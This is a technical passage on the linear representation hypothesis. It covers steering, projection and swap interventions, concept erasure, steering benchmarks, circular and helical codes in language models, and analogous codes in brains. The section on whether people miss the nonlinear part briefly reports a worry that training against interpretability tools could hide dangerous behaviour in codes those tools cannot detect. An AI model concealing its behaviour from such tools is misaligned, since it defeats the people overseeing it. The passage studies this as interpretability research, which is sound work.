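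The effect of steering depends on more than the number a. Yao and colleagues note that activation vectors in language models grow longer from layer to layer, so the same addition makes less difference in a later layer. Some methods also rescale the steering vector to a standard length and others don't, which makes values of a hard to compare across methods.

A second operation removes a direction by projection. If v has length 1, the new vector is

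h − (h·v)v.

This sets the activity along v to zero and leaves activity at right angles to v unchanged. The choice of v matters here too. Suppose again that the first unit carries s + c and the second carries c, so that turning a circle into a square moves the activity along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, c), which doesn't depend on shape. Removing the direction of the shape readout's weights, (1, −1), instead leaves both units at c + s/2. A threshold of 1 on either unit then still classifies three of the four objects correctly by shape.

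Researchers can add a direction to test whether it can produce a behaviour, and remove it to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Arditi and colleagues did both in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), using a vector for refusing requests, and both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues accept each result but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either supports. The vector's length matters when it is added but not when it is projected out, so the two experiments involve different mathematical objects.

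The third operation swaps part of the activity between two inputs. For a single direction, the researcher takes a base input with activation vector h_b and a source input with vector h_s, and computes

h_b − (h_b·v)v + (h_s·v)v.

In the two-unit code, suppose the base is a red circle, at (−1, 1), and the source is a blue square, at (1, −1). Replacing the base's value along the shape direction (1, 0) with the source's gives (1, 1), the vector for a red square. If the network uses this direction for shape, it should now respond as it does to a red square. A swap is a more specific test than steering because the prediction is an exact output, and because the new amount of activity along v comes from a real input.

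A method called distributed alignment search extends this to several dimensions. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the new vector is

Rᵀ[(I − Π)R·h_b + Π·R·h_s].

R rotates the activation space, Π selects some of the rotated coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and Rᵀ reverses the rotation. The researcher chooses in advance how many coordinates Π selects, then trains R.

Because of that training, the method can find a direction that changes the output even though the network does not normally use it. Suppose one unit encodes shape but has no effect on the output, while a second unit is always at 0 but would affect the output if it changed. A circle then produces (−1, 0) and a square produces (1, 0), but the network does not use the difference. Let v be the diagonal direction, (1, 1) divided by √2. Replacing the circle's component along v with the square's gives (0, 1). The second unit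 is now active and the output changes, which wrongly suggests that the network normally uses shape information along v. Swapping the units one at a time would expose the error, since neither swap changes the output.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Researchers sometimes use concept erasure to remove a concept from a model, for example to stop it from using a person's gender. A typical procedure trains a linear probe to detect the concept, removes the direction the probe finds, and repeats both steps until new linear probes can no longer detect the concept.

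A network may still encode a concept after the concept's linear direction is removed. In the three-unit code, removing the first unit's direction leaves c and s·c. Both are positive for a red square and negative for a blue square, but they have opposite signs for either circle. Recovering shape is now an XOR problem, which no linear readout can solve. But multiplying the two remaining units gives c·s·c, which equals s because c² is always 1, so a nonlinear classifier or a later layer of the network could still recover shape perfectly.

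In real networks too, removing one direction, or even several, can leave behind some of what the network encodes about a concept, as in the concept-erasure work that one of Millidge's readers cited. Such results are evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, at least for those concepts and layers. They also make it harder to interpret a removal that has no effect, because the network may not use the concept, or it may use the part that the projection missed.

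### Measuring and steering with one geometry

Probe weights and steering vectors often differ, but in the last layer of a language model there is an exact relationship between them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derived it from the way such models choose words. The model turns the text so far, x, into a final activation vector λ(x), and it has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

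log[P(queen)/P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The difference between the two word vectors is therefore a linear readout of which word the model assigns the higher probability. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair, meaning they differ only in the concept of interest, here gender. If the difference points the same way for "man" and "woman" and for all other such pairs, that shared direction measures gender in general.

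Steering requires a vector that raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without also raising, for example, the odds of "King" over "king". Suppose the direction for gender is g = (1, 0) and the direction for capital letters is z = (1, 1). Adding g to λ(x) raises both log-odds by 1, because g·g and g·z are both 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged. The best steering vector is therefore the one at right angles to the unwanted concept's direction, rather than g itself.

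Park and colleagues connect g to the steering vector by changing how angles are measured. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and capitalisation can. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which the directions of all such pairs are at right angles. Their version is

⟨g, z⟩ = gᵀ·Cov(γ)⁻¹·z,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The steering vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹·g. In the example, an inverse covariance matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes ⟨g, z⟩ zero and turns g into (1, −1). The formula rests on the assumption that the value of one concept for a randomly chosen word carries little information about the other. Whether a word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

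Ordinary angles can't be used for this, because training doesn't determine them. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every activation vector by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angle between any two concepts.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as verb tense, plurals and translation from English to French. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between counterfactual pairs aligned with the concept's direction much more closely than differences between random pairs did. They tested each pair against a direction computed from the other pairs. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, whereas the gender direction did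 not.

In the steering test, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was initially "king". Applying a gender vector at a strength of 0.2 changed it to "queen", and at 0.4 "king" was no longer among the top five. The same vector barely changed the relative probability of "King" and "king".

Part of this success was inevitable, because the last layer's output depends on λ(x) only through weighted sums. Adding any vector that has a positive inner product with γ(queen) − γ(king) must therefore raise the odds of "queen" over "king". The informative result is that one vector worked for many pairs of words. Park and colleagues say that their theory does not cover intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments have usually found the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in those layers.

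The method also needs pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that no pair of words corresponds to truthfulness, and that one pair can represent several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they also name two playing cards and two chess pieces.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) also criticized the right-angle result in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They reran the code from a follow-up paper by Park's group with different concepts and found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although opposites should point in opposite directions. They found the same pattern in categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and in random word vectors that did not come from a trained model.

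In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,000, so random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. Multiplying word vectors by the inverse covariance also spreads them out, which brings the angles between them closer to 90 degrees. Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that a model treats two concepts as separate. This criticism applies much less to the finding that counterfactual pairs share a direction, because random pairs were tested for comparison and did not share one.

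### From one bridge to 500 concepts

In the best-known success of steering, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing its activity made the model talk more about the bridge. They fixed the latent at a chosen value instead of adding a constant amount. If the latent's value would otherwise be f, its direction is d and the target is t, this adds (t − f)d to the activation vector, so less is added when the latent is already active.

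This is clear evidence that the direction can control what the model writes about. But one striking case is little evidence of how often steering works, and Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that results vary with the prompt and the individual example. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that early successes with honesty, harmlessness and refusal suggested that such properties lie roughly along one dimension, but that later work made this view less optimistic.

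Some of the variation is predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions and the two classes are well separated. Similarity of direction is measured by the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. This average is 0.71 for shape in the three-unit code, where the red and blue steps are at right angles, and would be 1 without the product unit. A concept whose direction changes with context should therefore be harder to steer, even if a probe can decode it perfectly.

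Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with the alternatives on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts and two layers in each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested how well each method detected text containing a concept and how well it steered the model to include the concept in answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The table gives averages.

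| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

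Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but the worst for steering. The difference between class averages detected concepts as well as the probes did and steered more than twice as effectively, which fits the distinction between detecting a concept and manipulating it. Simply counting words gave a detection score of 0.914, so the methods' detection scores are less impressive than they look.

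The low score for sparse autoencoders may reflect which latents Wu and colleagues chose. They relied on automatic labels, which they acknowledge often miss abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the LoRA result on the same benchmark.

A newer benchmark, SteerScope, also measures the side effects of steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured effects on areas including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No method that alters activations made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did without causing greater side effects overall.

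On the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Adding the direction given by the difference between class averages raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, adding this direction still raised the concept score by 0.31, but it lowered relevance by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58.

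The strongest method in that comparison, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. It adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each word according to the network's current activity, so it does much more than add one constant vector.

As a side effect, weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains. A general disturbance would probably lower scores whichever way the vector pointed. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the steered concepts are entangled with others, as happens when u·v is not zero for units that serve another purpose.

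Prompting's better performance makes steering less useful in practice, but it is only weak evidence against linear representation. A prompt changes the activity in every layer through the network's normal operations and may act along concept directions. A vector in a single layer could be part of how the model represents a concept even if steering with that vector works poorly.

Successful steering has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't single out one direction. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the vectors that several methods had learned for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Methods that act on all layers learned vectors with little similarity to one another, and these were nearly at right angles to the vectors from methods that act on one layer. If later layers depend on only a few weighted sums of the activity, even very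 different vectors will have the same effect when they change those sums equally. The Othello result is more specific in this respect, because the steering direction came from a probe.

### Stimulating visual cortex

In brains, the closest equivalent to steering is stimulation. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) stimulated face-selective sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex and biased the monkeys towards seeing faces. This shows that activity there can influence what the animal perceives or reports.

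A linear readout would explain the bias. Suppose a monkey reports a face whenever a sum of IT activity, weighted by w, exceeds a threshold, and stimulation adds the vector p to that activity. The sum then rises by w·p for every picture. If this increase is half a standard deviation of the noise in the sum, the monkey's rate of reporting a face rises from 50% to 69% for a picture at the threshold, but only from 2% to 7% for a picture two standard deviations below it. The stimulation therefore changes the monkey's reports most when the picture is ambiguous.

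But the bias doesn't show that the stimulation followed the decoded direction. Any pattern p with a positive w·p has an effect of the same sign, and half of all possible directions do. A nonlinear readout could also produce the bias. Experimenters could test the direction by applying equally strong stimulation along several directions and comparing the effects. If the readout is linear, stimulation at 60 degrees to w should have half the effect of stimulation along w, and stimulation at right angles should have none.

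Such an experiment is hard to do with electrodes. A readout usually has both positive and negative weights, so moving activity along it means exciting some neurons and suppressing others in fixed proportions. Current from an electrode affects many neighbouring cells together. If two neighbours have weights of +1 and −1, raising both equally leaves the sum unchanged. Faces are easier to test because face-selective neurons cluster together, so the cells near the electrode are likely to have weights of the same sign. A concept whose neurons are scattered among others with opposite preferences could have an equally clear direction and show no effect of stimulation. Researchers can also use light to control neurons they have made light-sensitive, but this too usually changes the activity of many cells at once, in a pattern that rarely matches the decoded direction.

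### Controlling neurons with images

Researchers can design images that drive neurons, rather than stimulating the neurons directly. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) did this for chosen neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, using a network model of the visual system. A computer can adjust an image's pixels to maximize the model's predicted response, and the researchers can then show the image to the animal.

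This is a demanding test because the model must be accurate for pictures unlike those used to build it. In Lee and colleagues' terms, though, the test concerns how a representation is formed. Testing how it is used would require the animal to make a choice.

In principle, the same method could target a direction instead of a single neuron. Researchers could design pictures that move a population's activity along its decoded direction for "face" while changing other activity as little as possible, and check whether monkeys report more faces. However, a new picture also changes activity in the retina, V1 and every other visual area, so the monkeys' choices might depend on signals that bypass the recorded neurons. Steering a network avoids this problem because adding a vector at layer 20 leaves activity in the first 19 layers unchanged.

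Networks also allow much better controls than brains do. A researcher can run the same input with and without the vector, reverse its sign, or try a different vector of the same length. SteerScope includes a control vector made by shuffling the examples' labels before taking the difference between the two groups' averages. In an animal, each new direction of stimulation would require another long set of trials to average out the noise.

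## Representations that are not single directions

Most of the experiments so far looked for one direction per concept. Researchers have also found concepts in both networks and brains that are represented along a circle, a helix or some other shape. Lee and colleagues cite several of these as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Most still lie in a few dimensions that linear readouts can recover, and linear readouts fail completely in only one of the cases below.

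### A week on a circle

Suppose a system with two units represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day d at

(cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7).

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43).

Each coordinate is a linear readout, with a weight of 1 on one unit and 0 on the other. Other weighted sums distinguish groups of days. A straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest of the week, but it can't separate Monday and Wednesday from the rest because Tuesday is between them. Of the 63 ways to split the week into two groups, 21 are linearly separable.

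Moving on by one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees, which turns (x, y) into

(0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y).

Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the two old ones, and the same weights turn any day's coordinates into the next day's, including Sunday's into Monday's.

Yet no single direction puts the days of the week in order. For any direction, the weighted sum rises along one side of the circle and falls along the other, so at most four of the seven steps from one day to the next can raise it. No single steering vector can represent "one day later" either, because the steps differ. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), and all seven steps add up to zero.

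The circle is therefore not one-dimensional, but it is linear in the sense that weighted sums can read it and move it along. It needs a nonlinear step only when the number of days to add is itself an input. If α and β are the angles for the starting day and the number of days to add, the first coordinate of the answer is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

When β is fixed, cos β and sin β are constant weights, but when β varies, the system has to multiply two inputs, which a weighted sum cannot do.

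### Days and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They reasoned that an autoencoder with few latents active at once would need many similar directions to cover a circle. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activity from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order.

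Engels and colleagues also wanted to exclude pairs of separate concepts that only look two-dimensional on a plot. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might vary independently, so a researcher could treat them as two concepts. On a circle of weekdays, each coordinate restricts the other. If the first is 0.62, the day must be Tuesday or Sunday, so the second can only be 0.78 or −0.78. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense of lying in a small linear subspace, and say their title refers only to the number of dimensions.

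To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months but solved only 8 of 49 day problems and 10 of 144 month problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

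A model may solve these problems without moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. For "What is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted part of the activity from a month question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer with the month question's sum. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transplant produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

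These findings are compatible because they concern different places in the prompt. Engels and colleagues changed the activity at the word that names the day. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at that word, but at the end of the question, where the addition happens around layer 18, they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. The swap therefore shows that the model uses this plane to identify the day, but not that it rotates anything, since seven points in some other arrangement could also identify the day.

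Engels and colleagues noticed that "very late on Monday" moved Monday slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle of days represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the day's representation halfway to its neighbour's in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a vector of the same length that pointed off the circle changed it by between one and two hours.

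Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activity towards the centre of the circle instead of part of the way round it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They acknowledge that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

Their results are also relevant to how concepts combine. In excerpts from web pages, the activity for any one day was scattered by about 0.65 times the circle's radius. The researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and found that the preceding text mostly shifted the activity for all seven days together. Subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius. Context therefore roughly adds a vector, as Olah's definition of linearity requires, even though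 the days themselves have no common direction.

The shape matters for steering because a straight path can leave it. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activity is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, far from every day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along the curve instead. According to Gupta and colleagues, this changed behaviour smoothly because the steering took place close to the output. When they steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

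### Numbers and running counts

A circle can't represent size, because it returns to where it started. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B combine circles with a line. They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and found patterns in its activity that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They then modelled the activity for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and

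cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Combining a line with a circle gives a helix. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle for T = 10, which is useful for computing a last digit, but they have different positions on the line.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replacing the activity for that number with the activity the helix predicts for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the actual activity for the right number. Using as many directions as the helix does, but choosing them to capture as much variation as possible, raised the score by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. But for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the directions chosen to capture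 variation did better than the helix, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

If the helix description is right, a linear readout can recover each term in the formula. The term cos(2πa/2) gives parity its own direction, because it is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The helix illustrates Elhage and colleagues' point that concepts can be nonlinear functions of the input and still combine linearly in the activity. Addition, however, again requires products of coordinates. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models compute a + b by rotating one number's position by the other's angle, like the hand of a clock. Feucht and colleagues found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama's sums about days and months, although periods of 7 and 12 would seem more natural there.

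Researchers call such shapes "representation manifolds". *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell et al., 2025) gives a formal account of them. According to Gupta and colleagues, this account relates distances in activation space to the structure of the concept.

When a text has lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although it receives only a list of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026; first published online in 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages traced a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a probe's success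 doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along one direction. The researchers also tested whether the model uses the curve.

Ten latents in a sparse dictionary of the model's activity covered this curve in overlapping stretches. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. They explain the curve as a compromise between giving every count its own direction, which would use too many dimensions, and putting all the counts on a single line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

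Removing the six-dimensional subspace that encodes the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the line was about to break. Replacing the count within that subspace changed whether the model started a new line. Later in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The model therefore uses curved representations in intermediate steps but reads out the result linearly.

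### Order stored by size

A small recurrent network provides a clearer counterexample. Suppose that one unit has to store two symbols in order, each either +1 or −1, and that its activity is

h = (first symbol) + 0.1 × (second symbol).

| First symbol | Second symbol | h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |

The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates down the table, so no single threshold on h can recover it. A readout would first have to work out the first symbol and subtract its contribution from h. Steering the second symbol is easy, because adding 0.2 to h changes it from −1 to +1 whatever the first symbol is. The second symbol is therefore easier to steer than to read, unlike many concepts in earlier sections.

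In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. These networks process one symbol at a time and store the sequence so far in a single activation vector. The researchers looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols, but neither search succeeded in the smallest networks.

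They then noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new symbol enters the vector closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested that the network stores a symbol along the same direction at every position, but with a different size at each. If so, changing symbol A to B means subtracting A's vector and adding B's, both scaled for the position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

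| Units in the network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaling by position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The search for subspaces succeeded in a different small network that learned to copy sequences, so the method was probably not why it failed here. That failure is good evidence against the strong hypothesis, though it comes from tiny networks trained on a single artificial task. The 48-unit network has to handle 270 combinations of symbol and position, and networks with more units developed separate subspaces. All three interventions worked in the largest networks, so the success of one kind of intervention does not rule out another description of the same activity.

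### Rings and grids in the brain

Neuroscientists found circular codes in animals long before anyone looked for them in language models. A head-direction cell fires most when an animal faces a particular way. Suppose that a cell's rate is 10 + 5cos(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the direction the animal faces and θᵢ is the cell's preferred direction. This equals

10 + (5cos θᵢ)cos θ + (5sin θᵢ)sin θ,

which is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. As the animal turns, the activity of a population of such cells moves around a flat circle, like the days of the week. Real cells often respond to a narrower range of directions, which bends the circle into more dimensions.

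Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) found this ring in recordings from mice without using the measured head direction. The ring also appeared during REM sleep, so it can't simply reflect what the animal sees as it turns.

Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern on the floor. Cells that share the same spacing and orientation make up a module. If the animal moves one full spacing along either of two axes of the pattern, the module's activity returns to its starting state. Two angles, one for each axis, therefore describe the activity, and its possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found that the activity of a module lay on a torus in different environments and during sleep.

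A linear readout might recover the cosine and sine of each angle, but it couldn't recover the animal's position in the room from one module. If the spacing is 40 centimetres, two places 40 centimetres apart along an axis produce the same activity, so no readout, linear or not, can distinguish them. Combining modules with different spacings would resolve this. The recordings are much stronger evidence for the shape of the activity than for how other brain areas read it.

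Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) looked for a similar code for concepts. Their participants watched pictures of birds whose necks and legs changed in length, so each bird was a point in a two-dimensional space. In several brain regions, including the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are common, the fMRI signal depended on the direction of change in this space. The pattern repeated every 60 degrees, as one might expect from a triangular grid.

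The fMRI measure is indirect, however. Each signal pools a very large number of neurons, and the firing locations of the grid cells in a module are spread evenly over the space, so their total activity should stay about the same whichever direction a person moves. The six-fold pattern therefore needs a further explanation. Based on simulations, Bin Khalid and colleagues (2024) favoured one in which the cells also fire more when a person moves in directions aligned with the grid. They also found that the size of the signal depended considerably on the route. The bird experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any neuron fires in a grid pattern over the space of birds.

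### Roles and lattices

Other proposals still use directions but combine them with more than addition. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same activity. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each word's vector (the filler) by a vector for its role in the sentence, then adding the products.

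In a small example, the fillers "dog" and "man" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the roles "subject" and "object" are also (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for dog as subject and (0, 0, 0, 1) for man as object. Leaving out the verb, "dog bites man" is the sum of these vectors, (1, 0, 0, 1), and "man bites dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0). A linear readout can recover the subject, because the first and third numbers together give the subject's vector. But "dog" has one direction as a subject and another, at right angles to it, as an object.

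In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted this format to recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-symbol sequences. When they replaced the network's activity with the fitted version, the output was correct 99.97% of the time on average. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the format explained over 90% of the variation in models built to represent sentences, and over 60% in three language models. All the sentences had the same structure, so it is unclear how well the format would describe ordinary text.

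The role vectors must also be linearly independent for a linear readout to separate the fillers. The code in the smallest networks that Csordás and colleagues studied resembles a tensor product in which each role is a single number, such as 1 or 0.1. Two single numbers are never linearly independent, so a linear readout cannot separate the fillers in that code.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds concepts from attributes instead. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. "Bird" might require feathers, flight and egg-laying, and adding "can hunt" gives a smaller region for eagles. Ordered by containment, these regions form a lattice, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a smallest category that contains both and a largest category that both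 contain. The regions are convex, as Gärdenfors proposed for natural concepts, but a single linear readout usually cannot separate a region with several flat sides from everything else.

Xiong reports support for this from five sets of concepts in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, so the test is whether the lattice matches WordNet's hierarchy. The result also depends on GPT-4o, which chose the attributes and decided which objects had them.

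### Whether people miss the nonlinear part

In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge worried that people notice only the linear part of a network. This worry assumes that human brains can perceive only linear features. He added that training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear codes that the tools can't detect.

The claim about brains is weak if taken literally, because people learn XOR categories and recognise faces, whose identity is a highly nonlinear function of the image. Researchers also don't have to perceive a network's concepts directly. They saw the circles by plotting activity, and they found the code that stores order by size by testing a series of interventions.

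The argument is much stronger if it concerns researchers' tools. One reader of Millidge's post suggested that researchers' familiarity with linear algebra may make every problem look linear, and Csordás and colleagues say that researchers have barely explored nonlinear codes in interventions. Even Engels and colleagues' search for multidimensional shapes began with a linear dictionary. Among 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, they found few such shapes that they could interpret. They don't know whether these shapes are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether the method was too weak to find them.

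Nonlinear probes can make linear representations look nonlinear. A successful nonlinear probe may have combined several linear concepts itself, as the probes for disc colour in the Othello model probably did.

Another test measures how much of a model's activity linear dictionaries fail to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues reported that their autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activity unexplained. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map from the original activity could predict about half of what such autoencoders leave out. That half may well contain ordinary directions that the dictionary was too small to include. The rest could come from nonlinear codes or from errors the autoencoder itself introduces.

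The unexplained share is a poor measure of nonlinearity because a dictionary can reconstruct a code perfectly without showing its structure. Seven latents, one for each day, would reproduce the circle of the week exactly but would not show that it is a circle. In the one-unit example, two latents, one for positive activity and one for negative, would reproduce every value of h and leave nothing unexplained. But the second symbol would appear only as a small difference in how active a latent was, and no linear readout of h could recover it.

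## Linear mappings between network activity and brain activity

Researchers can compare a network with a brain by showing both the same stimuli and testing whether the network's activity predicts the brain's, usually with a linear regression. They don't need to choose a list of concepts to look for first. Networks trained only to label pictures or predict words predict brain activity surprisingly well. It is less clear how much of this success reflects a real similarity between the network and the brain, because the regression and the choice of stimuli can also produce good predictions.

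### Fitting an encoding model

A researcher can show several thousand photographs to a person in an fMRI scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researcher gives the same photographs to a network and records one layer's activation vectors. For each voxel, the researcher looks for a weighted sum of the layer's activations that predicts the voxel's response.

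Let each row of a matrix X be the activation vector for one photograph, and let y list the voxel's responses, with averages subtracted from both. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

|y − Xw|² + λ|w|².

The first term measures the prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, a regression with more units than photographs could usually fit every response exactly, including the noise. The penalty also settles ties. If two units always have the same activity and their weights should add up to 1, ordinary regression could choose 101 and −100, while ridge regression gives both units the same weight, slightly below 0.5.

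The researcher picks λ using part of the training data and then predicts the voxel's responses to new photographs. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the responses that the predictions explain.

Even a perfect model can't reach an R² of 1, because a voxel responds differently each time the same photograph appears. Suppose differences between photographs produce a variance of 4 and noise adds 12. The highest possible R² is then 4/16, or 0.25. This limit is the noise ceiling, which researchers estimate by repeating some of the stimuli. They often divide a model's R² by the ceiling, so a model with an R² of 0.20 explains 80% of the "explainable variance" but only 20% of the total variance in the recordings. Averaging four presentations of each photograph would cut the noise variance to 3 and raise the ceiling to 0.57.

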